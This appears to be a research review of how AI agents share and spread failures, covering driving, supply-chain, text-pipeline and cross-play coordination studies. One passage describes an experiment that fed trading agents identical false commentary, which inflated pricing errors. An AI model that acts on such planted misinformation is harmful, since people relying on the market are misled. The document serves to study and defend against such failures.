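The recall also shows the main advantage of a shared program, which is that one fix works for every car. Waymo began installing the corrected software on June 16 and finished by June 29. With ten different programs, up to ten makers would have had to find and fix their own versions of the fault. But a bad update could spread just as quickly, so there is good reason to install each update on a few cars first.

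### Whether human variety calms traffic

*Human adaptive variability stabilises collective traffic dynamics*, from June 2026, argues that uniformity is also a danger in ordinary driving because identical programs react the same way, so their small errors line up and grow into stop-and-go waves, while varied human reactions damp them.

The main data come from 25 cars that people drove in single file on a straight road in Hefei, China. The researchers picked four runs, kept the recorded movements of the lead car and replaced the 24 followers with simulated ACC cars. Average speeds hardly changed, but the ACC cars' speeds varied much more than those of the human-driven cars.

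| Run | Spread of speeds, people (km/h) | Spread of speeds, simulated ACC (km/h) | Extra fuel with ACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 5.9 | 31.4 | 370% |
| Mild disturbance | 11.6 | 35.1 | 396% |
| Strong disturbance | 26.8 | 47.3 | 331% |
| Repeated stop-and-go | 7.2 | 18.5 | 169% |

To explain the difference, the researchers studied 109 test-track runs by 11 drivers and compared human drivers with recordings of 22 production ACC cars. The time gaps people keep fit a bell curve with a tail of occasional, much longer gaps. Those long gaps are shortest, in seconds, at about 24 km/h and lengthen at higher speeds. An ACC car keeps nearly the same time gap at every speed. The researchers think the extra room people leave at higher speeds absorbs some of the braking ahead.

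The size of the effect is doubtful. In the stable run, the simulated cars typically accelerated or braked at 6.2 metres per second squared, close to an emergency stop, even though the researchers had limited the ACC's commands to 3. The human drivers did not always damp disturbances either. The paper describes its chosen human runs as ranging up to "strongly amplified oscillation", and the drivers in the 2008 ring experiment produced a jam by themselves.

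More importantly, the comparison does not test variety. All the simulated ACC cars had the same settings, so replacing the people with them made the drivers identical, but it also stopped them from adapting their time gaps to their speed. The researchers did not simulate a line of differently tuned ACC cars, and they say their results do not cover mixed fleets. Such a line would probably not be stable either, judging by the mixed-make line on Dutch motorways.

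All 11 drivers changed their spacing in a similar way at speeds between about 14 and 34 km/h, and a maker could program the same change into every car, so the proposed explanation does not require drivers to differ. The study therefore shows that people adapt, and suggests that this may calm traffic. To find out whether variety helps, researchers would have to compare a line of cars that share one adaptive program with a line of cars that run different fixed programs.

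### How often language models make the same mistakes

Buying AI models from several developers may provide less variety than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards to measure how often each pair of models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

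Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2 percentage points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models did so too, even when they came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this agreement between accurate models. When the key is wrong, good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong, and such questions make up a larger share of the marked errors of a model that makes few real ones.

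Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which twenty firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at any firm, compared with the 0.3% expected if the firms' choices had been independent.

Newer studies measure the correlation of errors directly, so the effective-number formula applies. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The best single model did about as well as a majority vote. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three competing developers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026)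 had small models estimate unknown quantities.

| Task | Correlation between different models' errors | Answers combined | Worth in independent answers | Ceiling (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging sentence pairs | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Estimating quantities | 0.59 | 30 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Forecasting events | 0.77 | 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

For comparison, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, which limits a group of any size to the equivalent of 3 to 10 independent forecasters. Mixing models is still better than asking one model repeatedly. In the estimation study, answers from the same model correlated at 0.91, so 30 of them were worth 1.1 independent answers. Models from the same family were not measurably more alike than models from different families.

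In a group of different models, at least one often has the right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

These tests all use questions with an answer key. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) looked at actions instead in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each trade explained by the gap between price and true value. The remaining behaviour was more similar between more capable models, while sharing a developer made no significant difference. This is weak evidence by itself, because seven models make only 21 overlapping pairs, but it agrees with the finding on accuracy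 from Kim's team.

Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in which language models traded alongside random traders. With accurate information, more model traders kept the price closer to the true value. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which said that the displayed value was 25% to 30% too high and told the models to trade on a lower one. With only model traders in the market, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. The experiment shows that similar behaviour is harmless or even useful until the information behind it is wrong. Each market used a single model, so it doesn't show whether a mixture would have resisted the false commentary.

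*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a theoretical model to estimate how much capital AI agents need to cover rare large losses. A single agent needs $2,245. In a fleet of 256, each agent needs $153 if the agents are independent and $782 if they share one base model. The $782 figure depends on how strongly the shared model correlates the agents' failures, which would have to be measured in a real fleet.

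### Which differences make failures more independent

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for differences that predict separate failures. They collected open-ended answers from 38 models and measured how alike the texts were with a file compressor. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, then

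distance = [C(xy) − smaller of C(x) and C(y)] / larger of C(x) and C(y)

If each text compresses to 1,000 bytes and the two together compress to 1,600, the distance is 0.6. Texts that share many patterns compress well together, so the distance between them is short. The researchers repeated the measurement with the bytes of each text shuffled and subtracted the part of the distance that the shuffled texts accounted for, which left the differences in how the models order their text.

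Tieman and Markou then tested the same models on ten sets of questions with known answers. Agreement on wrong answers beyond chance was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and about half that, 0.086, for the most different. How much the answers differed in meaning had almost no effect (0.141 and 0.139), so two models whose answers seem quite different can still make the same mistakes. The link between difference and fewer shared mistakes is modest, and they did not test whether a team of models chosen for their differences makes fewer mistakes.

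Changing the form of the task can also reduce identical errors slightly. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models translated descriptions of programs into formal logic. When two translations used different formal languages instead of the same one, the rate of identical errors fell from 25% to 22% on one set of tasks and from 10% to 6% on another.

### How different agents must be

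If the aim is for errors to average out, using many models can't help more than using 1/ρ independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between the models' errors. At the correlations in the table, that limit is below three. To get the benefit of ten independent models, an assessor would need models whose errors correlate at less than 0.1.

A backup that has to work when the first agent fails must be much more different. If each agent fails with probability p, both fail with probability

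p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If each agent fails in 1% of cases (p = 0.01), two independent agents fail together once in 10,000 cases. At a correlation of 0.4, they fail together about once in 250. The backup still prevents about 60% of failures, but a safety case that multiplied the two probabilities would understate the risk of joint failure by a factor of 40. Keeping joint failures below twice the independent rate requires a correlation no higher than about p itself, so the agents have to be more different when faults are rarer. The measured correlations come from tasks on which models often fail, and they may not hold for the rare faults that matter most for a backup.

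The number of makers can also overstate how varied a fleet is. If each of five makers has faults that only its own vehicles share, a fleet split equally among them has the full variety of five makers. But if one maker has 80% of the fleet and the other four have 5% each, the fleet averages out faults only as well as one split equally among about 1.5 makers (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares).

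In San Francisco and Wuhan, the weak points were the remote staff, the rules for when a car should stop and wait, and probably the data link. Two makers could use different sensors and neural networks and still share all three weaknesses if they hired the same support company, used the same mobile network and told their cars to stop when the signal dropped. An assessor should therefore list what the agents depend on, cut off each item in a test, and count how many agents fail together. For conventions about who goes first, however, variety only causes clashes.

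## Testing whether chains of language-model agents enlarge disturbances

AI agents with a shared weakness can fail at the same moment, or one after another if each acts on the previous agent's mistake. Needless braking can spread down a line of cars in the same way, and engineers measure this by a car's gain.

### Defining gain for an agent

A language-model agent's input is whatever it receives from the previous agent, such as an order, a speed or a page of text, and its output is whatever it passes on. To measure the gain, a tester runs the same task twice, once normally and once with a small change to the input, then divides the change in the output by the change in the input. Suppose a purchasing agent passes on an order for 100 units unchanged but turns an order for 110 into one for 115. Its gain is 1.5, and three such agents in a row would turn 10 extra units into about 34.

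Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so the tester has to repeat both runs many times. Each agent also adds variation of its own. If g is the gain and σ² is the variance that each agent adds, then

variance after agent n = g² × (variance after agent n − 1) + σ²

With g = 0.8 and σ² = 1, the variance after the first four agents is 1, 1.64, 2.05 and 2.31. It rises even though every agent shrinks the disturbance it receives, so rising variance alone does not show amplification. Here the variance levels off at about 2.8, whereas with a gain above 1 it would keep growing until something stopped it.

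Some of the traffic theory has no equivalent for text. A car's gain depends on the period of the wave, but a wrong fact in a report has no period. Changes in speed can be measured directly, but a person or another model has to judge how much two paragraphs differ, since an edit as small as deleting the word "not" can have a large effect. An agent can also recognise a false statement and remove it, whereas a car close behind a braking leader has to slow down even if the leader had no reason to brake.

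### Twenty-two language models on a ring road

The comparison with traffic is most direct when language models drive the cars. Qi and Guan (2026), in *Sustained Heterogeneity*, simulated the 2008 ring-road experiment with a language model in place of each human driver. The 22 cars started at 30 km/h, evenly spaced about 6 metres apart on a 230-metre ring. Each car had its own copy of GLM-4-Flash, a model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Every half-second, the model received the car's speed, the gap to the car ahead, that car's speed and brake light, and the last five seconds of history. It wrote out its reasoning, then chose whether to speed up or slow down, by up to 2 metres per second. A fixed safety layer limited how sharply the car could accelerate or brake, and took over in emergencies.

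For comparison, Qi and Guan ran the same ring with conventional cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. Those cars averaged 7.81 metres per second, with a spread of speeds below 0.001. With language models in all 22 cars, the average fell to 5.44 and the spread rose to 2.12, because stop-and-go waves formed. The waves travelled backwards at about 19 km/h, much as they did with human drivers, but formed in less than a minute instead of about three.

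The spread for conventional cars looks too low. Qi and Guan say every car received small random accelerations, and their own tests imply that these alone would produce a spread of about 0.035. The language models' spread was still about 60 times as large.

They propose that the waves develop in three steps. First, the models' choices start to differ. Within half a second, 5 of the 22 chose an adjustment, although all the cars had started in the same situation. The small differences in speed then narrow the gaps between cars, in the worst case from 5.83 to 4.35 metres in about five seconds. Finally, a car that has come too close brakes hard, and the cars behind it brake in turn.

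Qi and Guan blame the safety layer for the hard braking, but their description of the layer does not fit that explanation. The conventional formula takes over only when the gap is below 2.5 metres and shrinking, while the first hard braking came when the smallest gap was still 4.35 metres. When they stripped the safety layer to a minimum in one run, the spread of speeds rose to 3.00 and the simulator counted 7,848 collisions. The waves can therefore occur without the full safety layer, and the language models themselves may have caused much of the amplification.

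The models' written reasoning shows how their choices diverged. Ten seconds into one run, three cars were travelling at 8.3 metres per second and slowly closing on the cars ahead. The models controlling the cars with gaps of 5.47 and 5.21 metres chose to slow down by 0.1 metres per second. The third car had the smallest gap, 5.01 metres, but its model chose to speed up by 0.5 metres per second. All three models' reasons included keeping a comfortable or safe gap.

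In 107 of that run's 600 decision rounds, at least two cars with similar gaps and closing speeds made opposite choices. This count probably overstates the inconsistency, because the published criterion for "similar" does not include the car's own speed. A car moving slowly out of a jam has good reason to accelerate where a faster one should brake.

### What the six controls rule out

Qi and Guan ran six control experiments to test whether a known mechanism could explain the waves. One varied the models' *temperature*, a setting that controls how random their choices are. The other five used conventional cars.

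| Cars on the ring | Spread of speeds (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Language models, usual temperature | 2.12 |
| Language models, lower and higher temperatures | 1.97 to 2.18 |
| Conventional, with strong random accelerations | 0.157 |
| Conventional, with random accelerations that persist for about half a second | 0.366 |
| Conventional, each with its own time gap and standstill gap | below 0.001 |
| Conventional, reacting half a second late | below 0.001 |
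| Conventional, with an older car-following formula | at most 0.035 |

On this ring, changeable decisions did far more harm than fixed differences between cars. The fixed differences caused no waves, although the longer average time gap slowed traffic to 6.80 metres per second. The language models did not behave like drivers with fixed styles, since none of the 22 cars kept the same overall tendency to speed up or slow down across five runs.

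Qi and Guan's controls do not establish their conclusion that they have found a new kind of instability, because the controls changed the source of the disturbances and the drivers' response at the same time. Random accelerations stay small among conventional cars, which damp disturbances, but the same accelerations might grow into waves among drivers that amplify them. Qi and Guan never measured the gain of a language-model driver.

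That gain may well be above 1, partly because of the instructions in the prompt. Under those instructions, a gap was fine unless it felt too close, the models did not always have to brake hard when the brake light ahead came on, and they were to keep creeping forward when the car in front slowed. This could make them react late, and a driver who reacts late has to brake harder. Running Gunter and colleagues' test of commercial cars on a single model-driven car would show whether the gain is above 1.

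A rough calculation suggests what such a test might find. Qi and Guan report that a conventional car passes on 18% of a 44-second wave, but putting their coefficients into the gain formula gives about 72%. At 72%, five model-driven cars among 17 conventional ones could keep that wave from dying out only if each enlarged it about threefold or kept adding new disturbances. At 18%, each would have to enlarge it more than 300-fold. Both figures assume small waves in free-flowing traffic, so they are only a guide.

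### How many model-driven cars it took

Qi and Guan also mixed the two kinds of car on the same ring at four densities.

| Cars on the ring | Gap at even spacing (m) | Language-model cars at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.5 | none, even with all ten |
| 14 | 11.9 | 11 (79%) |
| 18 | 8.3 | 9 (50%) |
| 22 | 6.0 | 5 (23%) |

At the highest density, traffic became congested in 3 of 10 runs with four language-model cars, 6 of 11 with five, and all 10 with six. When cars are further apart, small errors take longer to close the gap, so the following driver has time to correct them.

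Qi and Guan suggest that regulators could use these thresholds as safety limits, but the thresholds do not carry over to a longer ring. With 44 cars on 460 metres, the same density, none of three runs became congested at a share of 27%, although speeds still fluctuated. Simple amplification does not explain this, because the longer ring has twice as many of both model-driven and conventional cars. Giammarino and colleagues found the opposite effect of ring size for models of human drivers.

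The study also used one model and one Chinese prompt, and ran most conditions only three times. The conventional cars used a time-gap setting of 0.3 seconds, shorter than the shortest setting on any of the seven commercial cars that Gunter and colleagues tested. Qi and Guan leave tests of DeepSeek, Qwen and Claude to future work, so nobody knows whether those models, alone or mixed, would form waves on this ring.

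### Leaving a conventional controller in charge

*CoMAL* (2024) gives language models a less direct role in driving. The models discuss a plan and set numbers such as the target speed, maximum acceleration and minimum gap in a car-following formula, which then controls the car. According to Qi and Guan, the models update these numbers about once a second, while the formula recalculates the acceleration ten times a second and smooths out abrupt changes in the models' decisions.

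The design is promising because conventional cars with different fixed settings stayed steady on Qi and Guan's ring. But CoMAL's settings can change during the drive, and a model could choose a combination that fails the condition for string stability. CoMAL was designed to make traffic flow faster, and its experiments did not measure how many model-driven cars would start a wave. Nobody has run the two designs on the same road. An engineer could reduce the risk by letting the model choose only from settings with a known gain below 1.

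### Orders in a supply chain

The *beer game*, a classroom simulation from the 1960s, resembles a line of cars. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much beer to order from the next supplier up the chain. Deliveries typically take two weeks. Unsold stock and unfilled orders both cost money, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. A small rise in demand tends to become a much larger swing in orders at the factory, a pattern called the *bullwhip effect*.

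Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, gave all four roles to copies of one language model and played the same 25-week game 30 times. With Alibaba's small Qwen-3 4B model, the retailer's orders barely varied between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's varied widely. The variation also grew as the game went on. The pattern was the same when customers bought exactly four units every week, so the variation came from the agents.

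Long and colleagues measure growth by dividing the variance of orders at one stage by the variance at the stage below. This ratio can exceed 1 even if each agent merely adds some variation of its own, so it is not a gain. The extreme orders near the factory suggest that agents also amplify the variation they receive, but separating amplification from added variation would require runs in which the researchers deliberately changed one order.

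On average, these agents still had lower total costs than teams of students, by 77% with Qwen-3 4B and 33% with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. But GPT-5 mini's most expensive game cost more than twice its average. A company that judged the agents by their average cost would miss the games in which orders went out of control.

Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, built chains that mixed a weaker model with a stronger one, either DeepSeek-V3 with DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-4.1 with GPT-5. They ran each arrangement 32 times. In every arrangement, orders varied more at positions closer to the factory.

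Replacing a weaker model with a stronger one at only the wholesaler, distributor or factory reduced that stage's costs but increased the variance of orders and the total cost of the chain. The same change helped modestly at the retailer, where the model received data on real demand. Using stronger models at all four stages clearly helped. An upgrade that reduces one company's costs can therefore harm its suppliers and customers.

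Jiang and colleagues attribute the swings partly to the models giving too little weight to beer they had already ordered but not yet received, which led them to order more. People make the same mistake. By contrast, a simple formula that tracked recent demand and counted goods in transit did not significantly amplify orders. The models' typical order variance was similar to or lower than that of human teams. The two models in a chain always came from the same developer, so the results do not show what happens when rival developers' agents trade with each other.

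### Errors that pass through text

Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, used models from different developers: OpenAI's GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3 70B. The agents took turns answering questions on ten subjects, from the Roman Empire to black holes, and revising the answers. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored how far these lacked factual support.

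Chains of three agents reduced unsupported claims. The average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, a factor of 0.644 overall, or about 0.80 per step. But factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769, so the later agents seem to have removed or blurred some correct material too.

The factor of 0.644 depends on how bad the first answer was. If each agent passes on half the errors it receives and adds 0.13 of its own, the score settles at 0.26 wherever it starts. The same agents would then improve a chain that starts at 0.42 and worsen one that starts at 0.10. The score is also hard to interpret. One of its two parts compares a claim with a list of reference facts, and the published formula gives even a perfect match about 0.44 if the list has ten facts and the other nine are moderately similar.

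The information each agent receives probably matters a great deal. Jamshidi and colleagues gave every agent the original question and all the earlier answers. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes financial-analysis pipelines in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text, without sources or any indication of confidence. When nothing checked for errors, 60.7% of them survived to the end of these pipelines. The two studies' tasks and measures differ too much to compare the results directly, but an agent without the original material has little chance of noticing that the previous agent was wrong.

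Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, come closest to the method engineers use on cars. They run each task with and without a planted error, and another model scores how much the error changes the text entering and leaving each agent. The scores cover four kinds of error: false facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to the sources and irrelevance. Because one kind of error can cause another, each agent gets a table of gains instead of a single gain.

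Suppose false facts in an agent's input carry over to false facts in its output with a gain of 0.6, and to invented content with a gain of 0.3. If false facts in the input score 0.5, the output scores 0.30 for false facts and 0.15 for invented content. Yu and colleagues fit a table of these gains for each agent, then combine the tables along the paths that messages take to predict how the whole system will respond.

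They tested the method on three Qwen models in six arrangements, including chains, debates and votes. Their predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured responses, where 1 would mean ordering all the test conditions correctly. A method that left out the individual agents scored 0.47. Combining measured gains can therefore show which text-based set-ups are most vulnerable, at least when every agent runs on a Qwen model. Ranking the set-ups is easier than predicting the size of the damage, and scores limited to between 0 and 1 can't keep growing as a wave can.

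Agents can also receive the same error from several others at once, which does not happen in a single line of ordinary ACC cars. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) describes tests that planted one error in the first agent's instructions and tracked the share of agents that adopted it. In chains, the share rose step by step. An agent is more likely to adopt an error it receives from several sources. If each source independently has a 40% chance of causing an agent to adopt the error, three sources raise the chance to 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. A single agent's gain is therefore of little use for predicting how an error will spread without a map of who sends messages to whom.

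### Remedies that worked and remedies that failed

The simplest remedy in the beer game was a spending limit. Long and colleagues capped each agent's total spending at twice total customer demand. With Qwen-3 4B, this cut average costs by 22%, the cost of the most expensive game by 45%, and the relative variation between games from 26% to 12%. The cap prevents the panic orders that cause most of the damage, but it does not stop small swings from growing. It requires a reasonable estimate of demand, since a cap that is too low would block the right response to a real shortage.

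Long and colleagues asked the model for 10 or 100 answers per order and chose each order by vote, but the extreme orders remained. Voting removes random errors, but it doesn't correct a consistent tendency to overreact to shortages.

Long and colleagues trained one model on games in which it played all four roles, then ran separate copies of it. The average cost of a game fell from 1,585 to 952, and the cost of the most expensive game fell from 2,847 to 1,353. When they instead trained a separate model for each role on that role's own costs, the chain did worse than with no training.

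They interpret this as evidence that agents need to learn from the costs of the whole system. However, their best joint version, like the failed one, judged each decision by the later costs of the agent that made it. The difference was that all four roles shared one model and learned from one another's games. Competing developers would find that hard to copy, while a single company can impose a spending limit on its own agent.

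Sharing information helped in both studies. Long and colleagues found that total costs fell by 7% to 38%, depending on the model, when every agent could see current customer demand. In the experiments by Jiang and colleagues, sharing stock and backlog figures roughly halved average order variance in chains of DeepSeek-V3, from 39 to 20, and also reduced it in the mixed chains. But Long and colleagues also found that while five weeks of demand history with an analysis helped an older model, the more advanced models did worse with it than with current demand alone.

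Using stronger models is a less dependable remedy. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini throughout the beer game cut costs by 70%. But *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of larger models reached almost total agreement and corrected very few errors, while smaller models stayed more independent. More capable models write more persuasive explanations, which other agents may accept more readily. A stronger model may make fewer errors but be worse at stopping other agents' errors.

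A central agent that checks the others' work can limit errors. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes error amplification factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents with a central coordinator. The figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), which compared designs that used the same average amount of reasoning text. Both factors compare a whole system's errors with a single agent's, so they don't measure how much an error grows at each step. The independent agents also don't pass messages along a chain.

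*Biological Motifs* explains the benefit with a simple model. If four agents each make a mistake in 5% of cases and any mistake spoils the result, the system fails in about 19% of cases. A coordinator that catches three-quarters of the mistakes reduces this to about 5%. In that model the factor cannot exceed the number of agents, so a factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 agents. The model explains why checking helps, but probably not the size of the measured effect.

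Where a check is placed matters as much as how good it is. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, a check at the end of the pipeline only reduced the share of surviving errors from 60.7% to 58.4%. By then, earlier agents had turned figures into general statements. A checker can compare "revenue rose 12%" with the accounts, but it can't do that with "the company has strong momentum".

Yu and colleagues used their measurements to find the agent whose work had deteriorated more than its inputs could explain, and gave that agent relevant documents. Accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over the same system without documents. Giving documents to any agent would probably have produced part of that improvement. The system processed 16% more text, a small increase because only one agent had to read the documents.

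## Testing encounters between language-model agents from different developers

When agents work in a chain, each only has to handle the work it receives. Agents that trade or share a task also have to anticipate each other, as two cars do in a narrow street. Testers can therefore use cross-play, which pairs separately trained agents, as engineers do with driving policies. Researchers have run such tests on coordination, bargaining and pricing, although the main bargaining trial with real users paired models from a single developer.

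### What a good average can hide

The numbers in this table are invented. They give the percentage of orders that a buying agent and a selling agent complete correctly, depending on whose agent sends the first message.

| First message from | A replies | B replies | C replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 98% | 91% | 30% |
| Developer B | 89% | 97% | 92% |
| Developer C | 84% | 90% | 96% |

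Agents from the same developer succeed 97% of the time on average, and pairs from different developers 79%. If nine out of ten test encounters are between agents from the same developer, the overall success rate is 95%, and nobody has a reason to look further. Even the 79% average hides the worst problem, which is that 70% of orders fail when A's agent writes first to C's. The same two agents do fairly well when C's agent writes first. Developers A and C could each test their agents with B's and never find the fault, so testers need to check every pairing, with each agent writing first.

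### Coordinating without talking

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues ran the most direct cross-play test of this kind in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026). In one of their games, Cat & Dog, two players called Alice and Bob share a score. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall. She can signal to Bob by turning a light on or leaving it off, give up 5 points to remove the wall and show him the animal, or end the game for 1 point. Bob then either guesses the animal, scoring 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or ends the game for half a point.

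The players have not agreed what the light means. If Bob guesses, and p is the chance that he reads the signal as Alice intended, signalling earns 20p − 10 points on average. Removing the wall earns 5 points for certain, so signalling earns more on average only if p is above 75%.

Hayler and colleagues asked models from five developers to write programs that could play both roles, and told them the programs would have to work with other developers' programs. Each model wrote six programs. The table shows the average scores.

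| Model | Program paired with itself | With another program by the same model | With other developers' programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Average | 9.75 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

Almost every program worked well with itself. When programs from different developers were paired, the average score was slightly worse than random guessing would give, and well below the 5 points available without any convention. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were the most consistent with their own programs and did worst with other developers' programs. The middle column is a rough guide because it comes from only three pairs of programs per model.

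When the models played move by move instead of writing programs, their written reasoning showed how they clashed. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro reasoned that turning the light on would usually mean the first option, the cat. GPT-5.2 took the light as a warning and thought it naturally meant the dog. Many of the programs relied on alphabetical order, which fails if the two agents read the rules in different languages. In German, for example, the dog (*Hund*) comes before the cat (*Katze*).

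Another game is based on a 2024 video of two Waymos that each tried to yield to the other at a narrow passage. Two agents have to swap ends of a tunnel whose middle has room for only one. Programs written by four of the five models took about 5 turns when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with other developers' programs, the five models' programs averaged between 13 and 35 turns. Separately written Claude programs took even longer with each other, averaging 68 turns. That average is consistent with one pair passing in 5 turns and two pairs still being stuck at a 100-turn limit.

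GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast rarely got stuck with copies of themselves when they chose each move as they went, taking about 9 and 6 turns respectively. This is probably because a model's choices vary between runs, so two copies do not keep making the same move. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found that identical copies do well in games where both should choose the same action, but often do badly where they must take different roles. Shared training may make it harder for two agents to decide who goes first, although it helps them agree on a meeting place.

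Scores often drop in cross-play, but not always. Models from different developers sometimes share a convention. In a card game where the labels had an obvious order, Hayler and colleagues' programs scored 9.5 out of 10 across developers, because nearly all of them matched the letters to the numbers in the same order. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) mixed xAI's Grok 3 Mini with OpenAI's o4-mini in Hanabi, a game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. The mixed teams scored between 11.3 and 14.9, the scores the two models got when each played with its own copies.

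How much models agree also depends on what stands out to them. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on questions from earlier experiments in which people tried to choose the same answer without talking. In the main comparison, models from Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI coordinated about as well as people on the questions used in Amsterdam, but worse on those used in Nottingham, where they favoured options in the middle. Models from the same family agreed more often than a mix of families did. Extra reasoning did not improve coordination, and longer explanations sometimes ended in an arbitrary choice, such as the first item in a shuffled list.

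### Conventions that spread through a group

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn a convention instead of guessing it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) reports an experiment with groups of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Agents remembered only their last five encounters and did not know that they belonged to a group. Each group still settled on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the four models tested.

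The choice of letter was partly due to a bias that testing one agent on its own would not reveal. Given a choice between Q and M, Llama 3.1 picked M 51% of the time at its first encounter, which is no clear preference. By the third, it picked M about 56% of the time, because it responded differently to the same mixture of successes and failures depending on which letter had succeeded. This small difference then grew as agents copied successful choices.

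Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter. The share needed to convert the group ranged from 2%, or one agent in 48, to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group already used. In an experiment with people, it was about 25%. Groups of Llama 3.1 abandoned their less favoured letter without any outside pressure.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found a similar spread. Two models changed their convention when 20% of the group pushed for another, five needed 30% or more, and two never changed at any share tested. In two others, no convention formed. However, some of the conventions are doubtful. Six models seemed to agree almost at once, and for the five with detailed records, both agents chose the first name in the list in every one of the first 20 encounters. Those agents already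 shared a habit of choosing the first name before they met, so they had nothing to learn from each other. Ashery and colleagues avoided this problem by shuffling the list for every agent.

These thresholds come from groups that run on one model. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models to see whose label would win. In their main experiment, each population had eight agents running each of three models from the same family. Each agent remembered 20 labels, which at the start were all its own model's label. Agents were not rewarded for agreeing and only repeated one of their remembered labels to the next listener. In all seven families tested, the most capable model's label won most often, even though the labels were meaningless strings of letters.

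The researchers explain this by giving each model a strength, w, that measures how much it favours the majority of what it has heard. With two labels, if x is the share of agents' answers that use the first, their equation becomes

rate of change of x = x × (1 − x) × [w₁ × x − w₂ × (1 − x)]

The first label therefore spreads once its share exceeds w₂ / (w₁ + w₂). For the largest and smallest models in Google's Gemma 4 family, the fitted strengths were 3.44 and 2.52, so the larger model's label spreads once its share exceeds 42%. This is only slightly below the 50% threshold for equally strong models, and chance still decides many contests. With two labels and equal numbers of agents, the larger model won 67% of the time.

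When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families, the labels won 39%, 36% and 25% of the time, close to the one in three expected by chance. Two of the three models were versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so this is weak evidence about rival developers. The results suggest that a developer with much stronger agents could set conventions for everyone else without trying. They do not show how few committed agents could overturn a convention in a mixed group.

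### What talking adds

In Cat & Dog, one message about the meaning of the light would raise the score from 5 to 10. In a longer task, the agents also have to agree on how to describe things. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Collaboration Gap* with mazes on a six-by-six grid. Two agents each received a map with a different set of about half the squares hidden. They could talk freely for up to 50 turns and had to agree on every move. The score measured how much of the way to the goal they covered.

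Most of the 32 models could at least partly solve the mazes when one agent had both maps. Nearly all did worse when they worked with a copy of themselves. In one failed conversation between two Grok 3 agents, one gave positions as row then column, while the other read them as column then row. Neither agent noticed, because the start was at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5), which read the same in either order. More talk would not have helped unless one of them had stated which order it was using.

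Davidson and colleagues found clear differences between pairings of different developers' models, and which model spoke first made a large difference. OpenAI's o3 opened by defining its coordinates, saying where it thought the start was and asking for the missing squares. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but not its coordinates or its starting position. When a stronger model handled the first few turns before a weaker one took over, much of the lost performance returned. A developer can apply this result by having its own agent define its terms at the start, even without knowing whose agent will be on the other side.

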